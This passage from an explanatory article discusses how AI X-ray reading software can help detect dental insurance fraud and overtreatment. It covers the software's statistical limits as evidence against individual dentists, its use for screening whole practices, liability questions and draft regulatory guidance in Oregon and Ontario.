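Authorities can punish some overtreatment afterwards, but a fraud case generally requires proof that the dentist knowingly deceived someone. A dentist who fills an early lesion can defend the filling by saying that the lesion looked active or that the patient might not return. The ADA's guideline does not establish a standard of care, so departing from it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

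AI has been more useful against cruder fraud. In pilots with insurers, Pearl found that one provider had used the same image of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough*. Another had submitted one patient's full set of X-rays 18 times. Investigators can prove that two images are identical without agreeing on a diagnosis, so a provider can't defend reusing an image for different patients as an honest difference of opinion.

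An AI reading is much weaker evidence that a particular filling was unnecessary. The program tested in Amsterdam found 55% of decayed surfaces and left 99% of sound ones unmarked. If a dentist placed 100 fillings, 90 of them on decayed surfaces, the program would leave about 50 unmarked, and about 40 of those would have been on decayed surfaces. A prosecutor who treated each unmarked filling as unnecessary would be wrong four times out of five. The program would probably do better on the deeper decay that dentists usually fill, but accusing a dentist over one tooth would still be unsafe.

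The readings are more informative across a whole practice. If half of the dentist's 100 fillings were on sound surfaces, the program would leave about 72 unmarked instead of 50. An insurer could use such a difference to select practices for a blinded rereading, after allowing for the patients' ages and the kind of work the practice does. Some states are giving insurers less time to reclaim payments. Indiana has cut the period from two years to 180 days, ADA News reports, which spares dentists from old repayment demands but makes it harder to act on a pattern that takes years to appear.

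AI marks can also protect a dentist accused of overtreatment, who could point out that FDA-cleared software had marked the tooth. The patient would then struggle to prove that the dentist should have known better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Standard of Care in Dentistry* raises the opposite risk, that a dentist who misses decay might face a negligence claim for not having used AI. A dentist worried about both kinds of lawsuit would be safest using the software and treating what it marks.

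Dental boards can discipline a dentist for poor care without proving fraud, but they rely partly on complaints, and patients rarely know when a filling was unnecessary. Some regulators are now considering AI, including the Oregon Board of Dentistry (2026), which had a draft policy on its August agenda. In Canada, the Royal College of Dental Surgeons of Ontario's draft *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* advises dentists to tell patients before AI affects their care, to accommodate those who want little or no AI, and to keep an audit system that tracks the software's outputs and the decisions made with them.

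The Ontario draft creates no new requirements, although existing rules on consent and conflicts of interest still apply. Even so, the audit system could be most useful for enforcement. If a dentist's records contained the dentist's unaided reading of each X-ray, the software's marks and the treatment that followed, a board investigating one complaint could check whether the same thing had happened to hundreds of other patients.
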